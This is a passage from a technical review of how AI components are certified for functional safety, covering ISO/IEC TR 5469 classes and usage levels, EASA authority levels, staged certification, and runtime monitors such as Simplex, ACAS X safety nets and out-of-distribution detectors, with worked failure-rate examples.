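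A system can be high on one scale and low on another. A formula with three adjustable numbers is a very simple model, but if it alone determines when to shut down a chemical reactor, the plant relies on it completely and a failure could kill people. A model that recommends music to a driver may be huge, but nobody's safety depends on it.

Existing standards grade severity. For cars, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that engineers assess an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for each hazard, assign it to the safety goal that addresses the hazard, and pass it on to every requirement derived from that goal. A neural network inherits its ASIL like any other component, so AI needs no new severity scale. But an ASIL also depends partly on reliance on the system, because it reflects whether the driver can still prevent the harm. A system that leaves the driver less to do can therefore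 get a higher ASIL even if the possible injury stays the same.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC's TR 5469 grades AI by technology class and usage level. The technology class records how well engineers' methods can deal with the technology.

Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. A typical example is a simple linear function with hand-set parameters, such as one that estimates a motor's temperature from its current. A learned model can also be Class I if engineers analyse and verify what it has learned. Existing standards cover Class II technology only in part, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. ISO/IEC's example is a deep network that processes a car's camera images. For Class III technology, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. A general-purpose AI model that steers a car through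 city traffic would probably be Class III today.

One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a network are ordinary software and can be Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

The usage level describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The examples in the table apply the definitions to a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

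| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A network commands the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the braking rule that later runs in the car |
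| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test scenes for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | AI-based cruise control keeps a longer distance, so the emergency brake acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A music recommender runs in a walled-off part of the computer |

At levels A1 to C, the requirements depend on the class. Existing standards apply to Class I. Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers derive from the existing standards and the AI-specific advice in TR 5469. Class III has no accepted route. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, because safety depends on the separation rather than on the AI. Level D is also the only level where a model may keep learning in service.

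A developer who wants to use Class III technology therefore has a strong incentive to argue for level D, since the scheme offers no route at level C. For Class II, the entry is the same at every level from A1 to C, so a developer can see that braking and cruise control both need additional requirements, but not how much more braking needs. ISO/IEC call the scheme an example, and the detailed requirements will have to come from TS 22440.

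ISO/IEC work through two cases, the car camera and a warehouse robot whose network turns camera images into a depth picture that can trigger a protective stop. Both come out as A1 and Class II. For the car, they list seven properties that need attention, including robustness and the ability to generalize, and show possible measures for one of them, the specification of what the network should learn. For example, two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10%. The network counts as Class II because developers can name methods of this kind. This is a fairly low bar, since naming methods doesn't show that they reduce the risk enough for a given SIL or ASIL. Neither case includes a target failure rate.

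In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German occupational safety institute, objected that the usage levels in a draft of the scheme ignore the risk from the whole system. Level A1 covers both a network that stops a slow warehouse cart and one that brakes a train. The published report partly meets this objection, because the requirements for Class II start from existing standards, which grade risk.

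They also objected that the classes depend only on how well a technology fits the standards, not on any feature of the technology. This is still true, so a network could move from Class II to Class I because a committee has published a new standard, even if the network's weights haven't changed. The classes make sense as a record of what engineers currently know how to assure, but not as a measure of complexity or danger.

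### EASA's three levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much of the work it leaves to people. At Level 1, AI assists a person or augments what the person can do. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, where the AI can make decisions automatically while a human oversees it. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. On a landing approach, a Level 1 system might highlight the runway on a display, a Level 2 system might fly the approach while the pilot supervises, and a Level 3 system might land a cargo aircraft with nobody on board.

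EASA called the step to Level 2 an advance in "authority level", which fits because the scale measures reliance on the model, regardless of its size. According to *easa ai concept paper*, an unofficial explainer, severity is separate here too, and each AI subsystem also gets an assurance level that reflects how much damage a failure could do.

Reliance on a model and the model's complexity can vary separately, but EASA's publications make them easy to confuse. The agency issued guidance on Level 1 in December 2021 and later added Level 2. Its proposed Issue 03 then added both a higher level of authority (Level 3) and a harder kind of model (one trained by reinforcement learning). A model trained by reinforcement learning could merely advise a pilot, and a small fixed network could control a drone without human supervision.

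EASA's levels also differ from the usage levels of TR 5469. The music recommender picks songs without human approval, so it has full authority over its task, but its usage level is D because it cannot affect a safety function. The European research project SAFEXPLAIN defines another scale with three levels of reliance.

### Three versions of pedestrian braking

Suppose a carmaker uses the same frozen network and camera in three products. In the first, the network only warns the driver, in the second it brakes under a monitor, and in the third it brakes alone.

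The warning system fits usage level C, because a warning changes how often the car gets into an emergency. Level D would be hard to defend, since the purpose of the warning is to change what the driver does. If the safety case relies on the warning to prevent collisions, the warning becomes a safety function, and the network moves up to level A1 or A2.

Adding a monitor doesn't automatically lower the usage level of a braking network. ISO/IEC's example car has monitors around its camera network, but the network is still A1. In Morikawa and Matsubara's monitoring concept, the network no longer counts as safety-related. Which view is right depends on the hazard. A simple monitor could prevent unnecessary braking by blocking the brakes unless a radar also registers an obstacle, and the network's false reports would then do little harm. But if the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor has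 to detect that person by some other means to prevent a collision, and if it can't, the car still depends on the network.

The network that brakes alone is also A1. EASA's scale wouldn't distinguish the two braking systems either, because in both a driver supervises an automatic decision. Neither scale accounts for how much other equipment backs up the network, although this greatly affects the evidence needed.

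The evidence in the table follows from the hazards of this example and not from a published checklist.

| Version | Usage level | Closest EASA level | Evidence that it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns only | C | 1 | Data and test results for the operational design domain; rates of missed and false warnings; proof that the warning software cannot disturb the brakes; a study of how drivers behave after months of use |
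| Brakes under a monitor | A1, unless the monitor covers the hazard | 2 | Hazard analysis of unnecessary braking; error rates at the setting used for braking; a monitor developed to the full integrity level; measured monitor coverage; analysis of common-cause failures |
| Brakes alone | A1 | 2, or 3 without a driver | Proof that long runs of missed frames are rare enough to meet the whole target; a reliable way to detect that the car has left its operational design domain; these replace the evidence about the monitor |

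Most of the evidence accumulates from one row of the table to the next, but the evidence for the monitor does not. A carmaker that removes the monitor loses the part of its safety case that was easiest to prove, and has to make up for it with more evidence about the network.

### From small fixed networks to foundation models

Other staging schemes are based on the model's complexity and start with small networks whose weights no longer change. If a network takes three sensor readings as input and engineers divide the range of each into 100 steps, they can quickly test all one million combinations. They can't do this with a camera, because a one-megapixel grey image with 256 brightness levels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour are also more practical when the network is small.

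IEC 61508 recommends limiting the size of software modules to keep them simple. For neural networks, ISO/IEC suggest measuring size by the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. The type of model isn't a reliable guide to its simplicity, since even decision trees, which engineers traditionally consider easy to explain, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

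Large perception networks, such as the pedestrian detector, come next. Their specification is the training data, so developers must watch for data drift, a change in the input that makes those data less representative. A new season or a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical properties can cause it.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can also be wrong. ISO/IEC describe a system that earns a reward for detecting people with a moving camera. It may learn to follow one person, which earns a constant reward, and miss critical events elsewhere. Developers therefore need to justify the reward as well as the data, and to keep the system away from real hazards while it tries things out. They also can't rely on a fixed set of recorded images for testing, because the model's actions change what it sees next. If the model continues to learn after installation, its behaviour gradually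 moves away from what the developers verified.

Foundation models are large models trained on broad collections of data and then used for many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind, and some foundation models also process images or produce robot actions. Foundation models are hard to certify because their tasks are open-ended, so it is difficult even to specify correct behaviour. A developer who buys such a model may also have no access to its training data and no control over when the supplier replaces it.

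This order matches the difficulty of the assurance work well, but it would keep foundation models out of safety engineering until the end, even for jobs where a simple program could check the result.

### Staging by what engineers can check

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes staging certification by "assurance tractability" instead of model capability. Assurance tractability is how far engineers can specify correct behaviour, check it independently and enforce it in operation.

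The work would begin with tasks that have a clear test of correctness. A foundation model might draft a formal safety requirement, translate code or propose a property that a program should always have. A separate tool, such as a theorem prover or a simulator, then checks the draft, and engineers accept only what passes. This stage also includes verifying small guardrail components. Human review is still needed, because a formula can be well-formed and still not match the requirement it came from.

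The next step is to assure whole systems built from checked parts. Each part has a contract that states the conditions it needs and the properties its output should have when those conditions are met. For the pedestrian detector, the conditions might include daylight and a clean lens. Researchers would have to show that claims about the whole system still hold when a part is replaced, the surroundings change or the data shift, within stated limits. Existing competitions compare tools that verify individual networks or systems controlled by them, and Zheng and colleagues want benchmarks that cover the whole chain.

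The next stage is systems that act on their own. The learned controller has authority only while a monitor finds that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Otherwise, a simpler controller with verified safety properties takes over. The certificate would cover this whole mechanism and whether its guarantees hold in operation, as well as testing before delivery.

Engineers would try to verify foundation models directly only once all this works. They would start with small guardrail models and well-structured tasks in code and mathematics, then move to planners for a single field, then to scientific models constrained by physical laws, and then to models that combine images and text within a specified domain. Zheng and colleagues consider verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model a worthwhile long-term goal, but not a condition for using one safely.

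The principle resembles the idea behind the technology classes, which also depend on whether suitable methods exist. But Zheng and colleagues apply it to tasks, so the same model can belong to the first stage for one job and the last for another. This conflicts with TR 5469, which has no route for Class III technology even as a development tool. The proposal avoids the problem by relying on the checker instead of the model, which is convincing wherever a good checker exists.

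Pedestrian detection has no such checker. If a program could reliably tell whether the network was right about an image, engineers would install that program in the car. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, later reasoning can be formally correct but describe the wrong scene. Their stages therefore postpone the hardest part of the problem. They also lack target failure rates and criteria for moving from one stage to the next, so an assessor couldn't apply them yet.

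### Does a certificate at one stage support the next?

The case for staging is largely practical. Staging matches the effort to the risk, and early mistakes do less harm. A carmaker could sell the warning system first, collect experience on real roads and enable braking later. Assessors would also get to know the technology before lives depended on it.

If the weights, the camera and the operational design domain stay the same, the warning system's training records, labelled data and many of its test results also apply to the brake. But the developers will probably raise the score at which the network reports a pedestrian, because false braking does more harm than a false warning. They then have to measure the rates of false detections and missed pedestrians again.

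Road experience with the warning system also reveals little about how often it misses pedestrians unless someone reviews the recordings or compares them with another sensor. The car can't log a pedestrian it never detected. Without such checks, even a million uneventful hours are weak evidence that misses are rare, because attentive drivers will have braked for most of the people the network overlooked.

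A certificate at usage level D supports the next stage less than a certificate at any other level. The assessor accepts the system because the AI can't affect the safety function, so the assessor has little reason to examine what the AI does. If the developer later wants to move the same model to level A1, the earlier certificate provides evidence about the partition but not about the model.

Each new stage on the scale of complexity also brings a new model with new weights. The development process, the tools and perhaps the data remain useful, but the old test results don't apply. Zheng and colleagues hope that if a replacement fulfils the same contract as the old component, engineers will need to renew only the evidence that depends on the change. This conflicts with Morikawa and Matsubara's view that retraining means validating the whole system again.

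Whether engineers can reuse evidence when they replace a model probably depends on the contract. If it limits only the average miss rate, a replacement whose misses come in long runs could pass and make the car far more dangerous. That replacement would fail a contract that also limits runs of misses. Engineers can reuse evidence only to the extent that they knew beforehand which properties the rest of the system relied on.

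### When people come to rely on advice

A system that only gives advice can become safety-critical without any change to its software. For ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents two models for use after a leak. The first estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, and the second then forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of the predicted concentration with confidence bounds and can act early. An independent emergency shutdown triggers automatically when the gas reaches a flammable concentration.

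Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to usage level D because it can't interfere with the shutdown. This is technically right, since a wrong forecast cannot keep the valves open. But level C fits better by ISO/IEC's example of that level, an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system", because the system exists to help operators avoid a shutdown. The choice matters because level D, unlike level C, permits the models to learn during operation.

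Suppose the forecasts are good and operators gradually stop watching the raw sensor readings. If the models then underestimate leaks, the operators act too late and the emergency shutdown is needed more often. An accident becomes more likely, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before, because each additional demand is another chance for it to fail. The confidence bounds may reduce this risk if operators pay attention to them.

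The same can happen with the pedestrian warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaided driver overlooks 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the warning system misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent and the driver stays just as attentive, both miss the pedestrian in only 1 encounter in a million. But if the driver starts to rely on the warning and overlooks 1 pedestrian in 50, both miss in 1 encounter in 5,000, which is twice the unaided driver's rate. With these numbers, the warning improves safety only if the driver who uses it overlooks fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100.

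Too little trust can also cause harm. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. They conclude that human supervision sometimes doesn't reduce risks enough and can add new ones.

Starting with advisory systems remains an option, but these cases show that calling a system "advisory" is an assumption that needs evidence. A developer who claims level C or D should state what the operators are expected to do without the AI and check whether they still do it. On the hydrogen ship, one simple check would be to compare the number of emergency shutdowns per leak before and after the forecasts are introduced. If the rate goes up, the operators are relying on the AI more than its classification allows.

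## How can a monitor make an untrusted network safe to use?

A monitor lets developers use a network that they can't certify on its own. The network does the difficult part of the task, a simpler component checks it, and the system switches to a safe reaction when the network fails the check. The safety argument then depends mostly on the monitor and the reaction, which engineers can specify, program and review as the existing standards require.

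A warehouse cart might use a network to choose its speed and direction from camera images. Ten times a second, the network outputs a command, such as 2 m/s straight ahead. The monitor receives the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner and calculates whether the cart could still stop in time. At 2 m/s, a cart that brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the obstacle is farther away than that, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, or if no command arrives in time, a switch disconnects the network and applies the brakes. The monitor can be much simpler than the network because it only has to check whether the cart can still stop, not whether the command is a good choice.

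An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup controller that keeps it flying, perhaps less efficiently. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes monitors, which protect against wrong output, from backups, which protect against having no output. Industry usually combines them, and aviation guidelines from 1996 listed both.

### How the integrity level is divided

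The main attraction of the pattern is that the network needs less rigour than the function it serves. If the function needs DAL A, the most demanding level in aviation, current practice allows a design in which the monitor and the backup meet DAL A and the complex component only DAL C. Fenn and colleagues list what a developer must show to get this relief for a network:

- The network still meets at least DAL C, and nobody has already claimed the same reduction at a higher level of the design.
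- The monitor correctly detects all failure conditions of the network under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

This is stricter than Morikawa and Matsubara's monitoring concept, in which the network no longer counts as safety-related. Fenn and colleagues thought partitioning could probably keep the network from disabling the monitor, but were unsure whether anyone could meet the other two conditions. DAL C now looks feasible for some networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that reached it for selected applications, such as recognizing runway signs. Detecting every failure is much harder, and a monitor that catches 99.99% of failures would not meet the condition.

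The division also depends on where engineers draw the boundary around the network. Suppose one program crops and brightens the camera image before both the network and the monitor use it. Developers would normally treat that program as part of the network, but an error in it could cause errors in both. They therefore have to either develop it with the same rigour as the monitor or have the monitor use the raw image.

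### Inputs, outputs and physical state

An input monitor checks the network's input data or operating conditions. It could reject an overexposed image, or use a rain sensor to detect that a car has left its operational design domain. It can act before the network produces a wrong answer, but an image that passes the check can still lead to one.

An output monitor checks the network's output against fixed criteria, such as a maximum steering angle. This works for outputs that are dangerous in any situation. Checking the output alone isn't enough for a result like "no pedestrian", which is dangerous only when someone is on the road. Fenn and colleagues add that if the network runs on fast special hardware, the monitor may compare the network's output with measurements from a different moment.

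A monitor of the physical state measures quantities such as the machine's speed, angle or distance from a wall, and checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety from that state. The check works the same way whether the danger comes from a badly trained network, a hacked one or one that responds too late. But engineers need sensors for the relevant quantities and a good physical model of the machine.

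### The Simplex architecture on a pendulum and a rover

Simplex is a well-known form of the pattern based on the physical state. It has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks in two machines. In both, the network and the safety functions share one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems.

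Their pendulum is a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm, and the controller has to keep it balanced upright. A network with 769 adjustable numbers does the balancing. The safe controller is a textbook formula that multiplies the deviation from upright by fixed factors. This formula can rescue the rod only if it hasn't tipped too far or too fast, so the monitor has to switch before the rod leaves the recoverable region. Nobody can calculate that region exactly, so Nesti and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid inside it:

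*V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

Here *x* contains the angles of the rod and the arm and their rates of change, and *P* is a fixed table of weights. *V* is 0 when the pendulum stands still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When *V* reaches 1, the safe controller takes over, and the network regains control only once *V* falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. When somebody pushed the rod hard, the network made things worse, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance.

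Calculating *V* takes less than half a microsecond, and the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. The control loop runs every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest measured round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. The monitor therefore also checks whether a fresh command has arrived.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. A bad command could push the rod from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state within one step, so a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states. An assessor would probably still ask for the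 prediction, or for proof that the margin covers the worst possible command.

The second machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor about two metres wide. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, delivers data ten times a second. The safe controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and at 1 m/s in a middle zone. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person must confirm before the network can drive again. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller ordered a stop within one LiDAR period of 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of 3 m/s, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time, before braking begins.

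Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones at nearly full speed, but kept the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. They justified the smaller size partly on the grounds that the network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s, so the safety argument relies on a property of the untrusted network. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output, which removed that limit. The rover still completed the course, but one successful run is little evidence that the side zones are large enough.

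The network and the monitor also use the same three distances from the same LiDAR. If the program that calculates them overlooked a low obstacle, the network could steer towards it and the monitor wouldn't intervene. Both experiments show that the switching works, but neither measured how many of a network's dangerous errors the monitor catches.

### Coverage, false alarms and reaction time

That share is the monitor coverage, and it determines how much the monitor contributes:

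*r* = *λ*(1 − *C*) + *m*

*λ* is the network's rate of dangerous errors, *C* is the coverage, *m* is the rate at which the monitor's own failures cause danger, and *r* is the rate that remains. The table assumes the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and leaves out *m*.

| Coverage | Remaining dangerous errors per hour | Highest SIL band reached |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10⁻³ | None |
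| 99% | 10⁻⁵ | None; SIL 1 requires less than 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.9% | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

A monitor that misses one error in 100 is therefore not good enough even for SIL 1 with this network. SIL 3 would require coverage above 99.99%, plus a monitor and a safe reaction that rarely cause danger themselves. The quality of the network still matters, because cutting its error rate tenfold reduces the first term of the sum as much as cutting the share of errors the monitor misses tenfold.

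*C* has to be the monitor's coverage of the errors that occur in use. A monitor may catch nearly all errors caused by a dirty lens and hardly any caused by unusual clothing, so *C* depends on how common each kind is. Breakdowns of the monitor also lower *C*. If the monitor is out of action 1% of the time without anyone noticing, its coverage over the whole period can't exceed 99%. Monitors therefore need regular self-tests.

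A stricter check usually catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor for the pedestrian-braking system checks 10 images a second and brakes needlessly after one image in a million. The car would then make a false stop about every 28 hours. If one in 10,000 of these stops led to a rear-end collision, false alarms would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour, which would be too high for SIL 2.

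Many monitors avoid false alarms by waiting for several suspicious measurements in a row, which delays their response. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so it can stop in time for a pedestrian 14 metres away. If the monitor waits 0.3 seconds for three images, the car travels another 4 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at more than 20 km/h. The monitor has detected the error too late, so the error doesn't count towards coverage.

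### Safety nets that store the right answers

Christensen and colleagues use "safety net" to mean a table of a network's known errors, though the term often refers to any monitor. Their example is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, but the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a modern flight management computer has about 512 MB. A network trained to reproduce the table needs far less memory, but it will get some entries wrong.

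To build the safety net, the developers train the network on the whole table, run it on every entry, and store the correct advice for each entry the network gets wrong. In flight, a check module first looks for the current situation among the stored errors. If the situation is there, the system uses the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal version advises pilots to turn, and its networks were right in 99.65% of about 2.2 million situations. The vertical version advises them to climb or descend, and its networks were right in 97.77% of about 36.5 million. With the stored errors included, the horizontal system took up 4.76 MiB and the vertical system 222.83 MiB.

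The combined system is always right by construction at the table's grid points. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives without a statistical estimate of how the network generalizes. But most distances and speeds during flight lie between grid points. The original tables interpolate between several points, while the combined system uses the nearest one. The guarantee doesn't cover this rounding, so an applicant would have to show separately that it is safe.

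The memory saving is also less convincing than the comparison with 4 GiB suggests, because the simplified versions cover far fewer situations than the real system. They store only the best advice for each grid point, which fits in one byte. A plain list of this advice would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than the safety nets take, and it wouldn't need a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. The method may save memory with that format, or for the full ACAS X, but the sizes measured so far don't show this.

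Fenn and colleagues examined an earlier design of this kind and concluded that, for assurance purposes, it is a single channel. The network has to be right wherever the table doesn't overrule it, so it gets no reduction in integrity level. The design does let developers check every answer before flight, but only because someone has already worked out all the right answers.

### The objection for perception

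Nobody has such a table for camera images, and a monitor that could reliably check the network's answer would make the network unnecessary. Fenn and colleagues describe the same circularity for monitors that adapt to the driving situation, because identifying the situation is itself a perception task.

Even if the monitor has its own sensors, it may well be the one that is wrong when it disagrees with the main system. Fenn and colleagues report this objection from other researchers, who expect the main system to have better sensors and more computing power.

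The objection is strongest for missed pedestrians, because the monitor has to detect them by itself. A radar can often expose a false report. Switching the network off doesn't help with a miss, because the car would then no longer be trying to detect pedestrians. A safe reaction would be to brake, slow down or alert the driver in time.

Engineers have several approaches, and in all of them the monitor checks for signs that the network's answer may be wrong, rather than trying to determine the right answer.

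### Plausibility checks and second sensors

Physical plausibility checks use facts about the world that hold in every image. For example, a pedestrian can't be six metres tall or disappear between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that check the position and shape of the network's boxes and look for objects that suddenly appear or vanish. Such rules are short enough to review line by line. But if the network has never detected a certain pedestrian, there is no box to check. These checks are therefore worst at catching long runs of misses, which endanger people most. The paper's experiment didn't include a plausibility check, so its detection rates don't apply to this kind of monitor.

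Another option is to correct an implausible or imprecise box. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method that enlarges every box by a mathematically derived factor. The enlarged box is proven to contain the whole object, provided the network has detected at least part of it. The method doesn't help with a missed pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

A second sensor can detect what the first has missed, especially if it works on a different principle. Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of their rover's safety functions because LiDAR measures distance directly and doesn't need a network to interpret the data. The rover can use such a simple check because it may stop for anything in its way. A car on a country road can't brake for every bush or plastic bag, so its monitor would have to tell a person from other objects, which is the kind of task that required a network in the first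 place. A second sensor works much better for a slow vehicle in a closed yard, where a needless stop does little harm.

### Uncertainty estimates

Many networks output a score or a range with each answer, and a monitor can reject answers that are too uncertain. This helps only if the stated uncertainty matches the network's actual errors. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes tests for this. The example is a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre of the runway. It might state with 90% probability that the distance is between 2 and 4 metres. An estimate is calibrated if such ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. For safety, Valentin also accepts ranges that contain it more often:

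P[*y* ∈ *T*ₚ(*f*(*x*))] ≥ *p* for all *p* between 0 and 1

Here *x* is the image, *y* is the true value, and *T*ₚ(*f*(*x*)) is the range to which the network assigns probability *p*. Ranges that are too wide make the aircraft more cautious than necessary, while overly narrow ones can hide a dangerous position.

A network can pass this test on average and still be dangerous, for instance if its ranges are too wide at noon and too narrow at dusk. Valentin therefore repeats the test for separate groups of images. At a 10% tolerance, each group needs about 10,000 images to keep the chance of rejecting a good network below 1%. Testing every combination of four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five distances would take 600,000 labelled images. Even then, a test with a 10% tolerance can't establish 99.99% coverage, which depends on the rare cases where the network is confident and wrong.

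In pedestrian detection, each score belongs to a box the network has drawn, so a pedestrian it misses normally has no box or score for the monitor to check. The uncertainty estimate is also an output of the network, so it can be as wrong as the network's answer in unfamiliar conditions.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, try to correct for this by including the surroundings. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian. A hazard analysis identifies conditions that make the pedestrian detector less reliable, such as fog, rain, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, then combines current measurements of these conditions with the uncertainty from the detector's data and model. The network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly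 and how certain that estimate is.

They also use simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car can operate. Engineers have to review these limits. For example, at higher speeds in heavy rain, one learned rule places the car outside its operational design domain when visibility is above about 2,600 metres, but inside it when visibility is worse. The rule probably reflects the particular scenes in the simulation.

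If the network estimates a quantity with a known worst value, the monitor can substitute that value whenever the uncertainty is too high. For example, when a car's estimate of the road's grip is too uncertain, the monitor can use the value for a slippery road. Fenn and colleagues accept this idea in principle but reject versions that reduce the safety margin when the situation seems harmless. For pedestrian detection, the worst case is that someone is standing in the road, so the car would have to brake every time the network's uncertainty was too high.

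### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network tends to do worse on inputs unlike its training data, so a monitor can try to recognize these inputs and reject them. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Valentin explains that such inputs are hard to define. A runway image with an eagle in the corner is unfamiliar if the training images contained no eagles, but the network will probably handle it well. Valentin suggests counting an input as familiar only if a true answer exists, several independently trained networks give similar answers, and their uncertainty estimates are valid.

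The thesis combines this with what it calls inherently safe design. Engineers train the network to represent meaningful quantities, such as sideways offset and heading angle, in separate internal variables, then test whether each variable contains only its own quantity. They can also withhold certain combinations from training, such as a large offset with a sharp angle, and test whether the monitor and the network handle them correctly. Separate variables could also make monitoring easier, because a monitor can check an offset in metres against the laws of motion, which it can't do with millions of unnamed numbers.

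Dario and colleagues measured how well several simple monitors work together. They trained a small network to find the runway in synthetic images taken during landing approaches, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images by a strict criterion, which also counted a badly placed box as an error. They then added three monitors:

- A domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits for a normal approach.
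- An appearance monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and amount of edges, and rejects values that were extreme or absent in training.
- A behaviour monitor compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections.

| Monitors | Share of errors caught | Images with uncaught errors | Correctly processed images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
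| Domain | 23% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Appearance | 20% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Behaviour | 20% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 48% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The last two columns are percentages of all images. Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The network had processed three out of four of those rejected images correctly. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the network was wrong on almost 18%, compared with 20% without monitors.

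The appearance monitor did hardly better than chance on these images, since it rejected 19% of them and caught 20% of the errors. The behaviour monitor was about twice as good as chance. The comparison is less fair to the domain monitor, which is supposed to reject every approach outside the limits, even if the network could have handled it.

Dario and colleagues also tested the appearance and behaviour monitors on artificially degraded images. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the appearance monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is a good result if strong noise is rare. In moderate fog, it caught about three quarters of the errors but also rejected 59% of all images although the network had processed them correctly. With moderate blur, like that of frosted glass, it caught only about 16% of the errors. The behaviour monitor caught just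 6% of the errors under strong noise. It relies on values inside the network, which the noise also distorts.

These monitors were deliberately simple and were tested on single images, with one small network and synthetic runways. Better methods may do considerably more. But a coverage of 48% cuts the rate of dangerous errors by only about half, while the network in the earlier calculation needed a cut by a factor of more than 1,000 to reach SIL 2. Dario and colleagues consider the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use. So many false alarms would also make the system rely heavily on its backup, which would have to be good enough to handle 41% of the images.

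Many of the more advanced detectors are trained on data, as Fenn and colleagues note, so developers would have to certify a learned monitor to a higher level than the network it monitors. Rules about position, speed or weather are easier to certify, but they can't detect an unfamiliar kind of clothing.

### Suitable tasks and the evidence they need

The pattern suits tasks where engineers can define danger using quantities they can measure without the network, and where the system can react safely in time. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these studies.

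| Task of the network | Check | Safe reaction | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing or steering a machine | Is the measured state recoverable? | Simple controller | Good |
| Choosing the speed of a slow cart | Is there enough room to stop? | Stop | Good |
| Collision advice from a known table | Is this one of the stored errors? | Stored advice | Good at grid points, but no lower level for the network |
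| Finding a runway | Are position, image and network behaviour normal? | Pilot takes over or aborts the landing | Partial |
| Detecting pedestrians at road speed | Does another sensor agree? | Brake, slow down or alert the driver | Fair against false reports, weak against misses |

A developer who uses the pattern for pedestrian braking has to build the monitor to the full integrity level and look for common causes of failure in shared sensors, processors and image-processing programs. The developer also has to measure the monitor's coverage on the network's real dangerous errors, separately for each kind. Showing 99.99% coverage with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 such errors, all caught by the monitor, and these are harder to collect from a good network because it makes so few. Engineers can provoke errors with degraded images, but then they need to justify why those errors resemble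 the ones on real roads.

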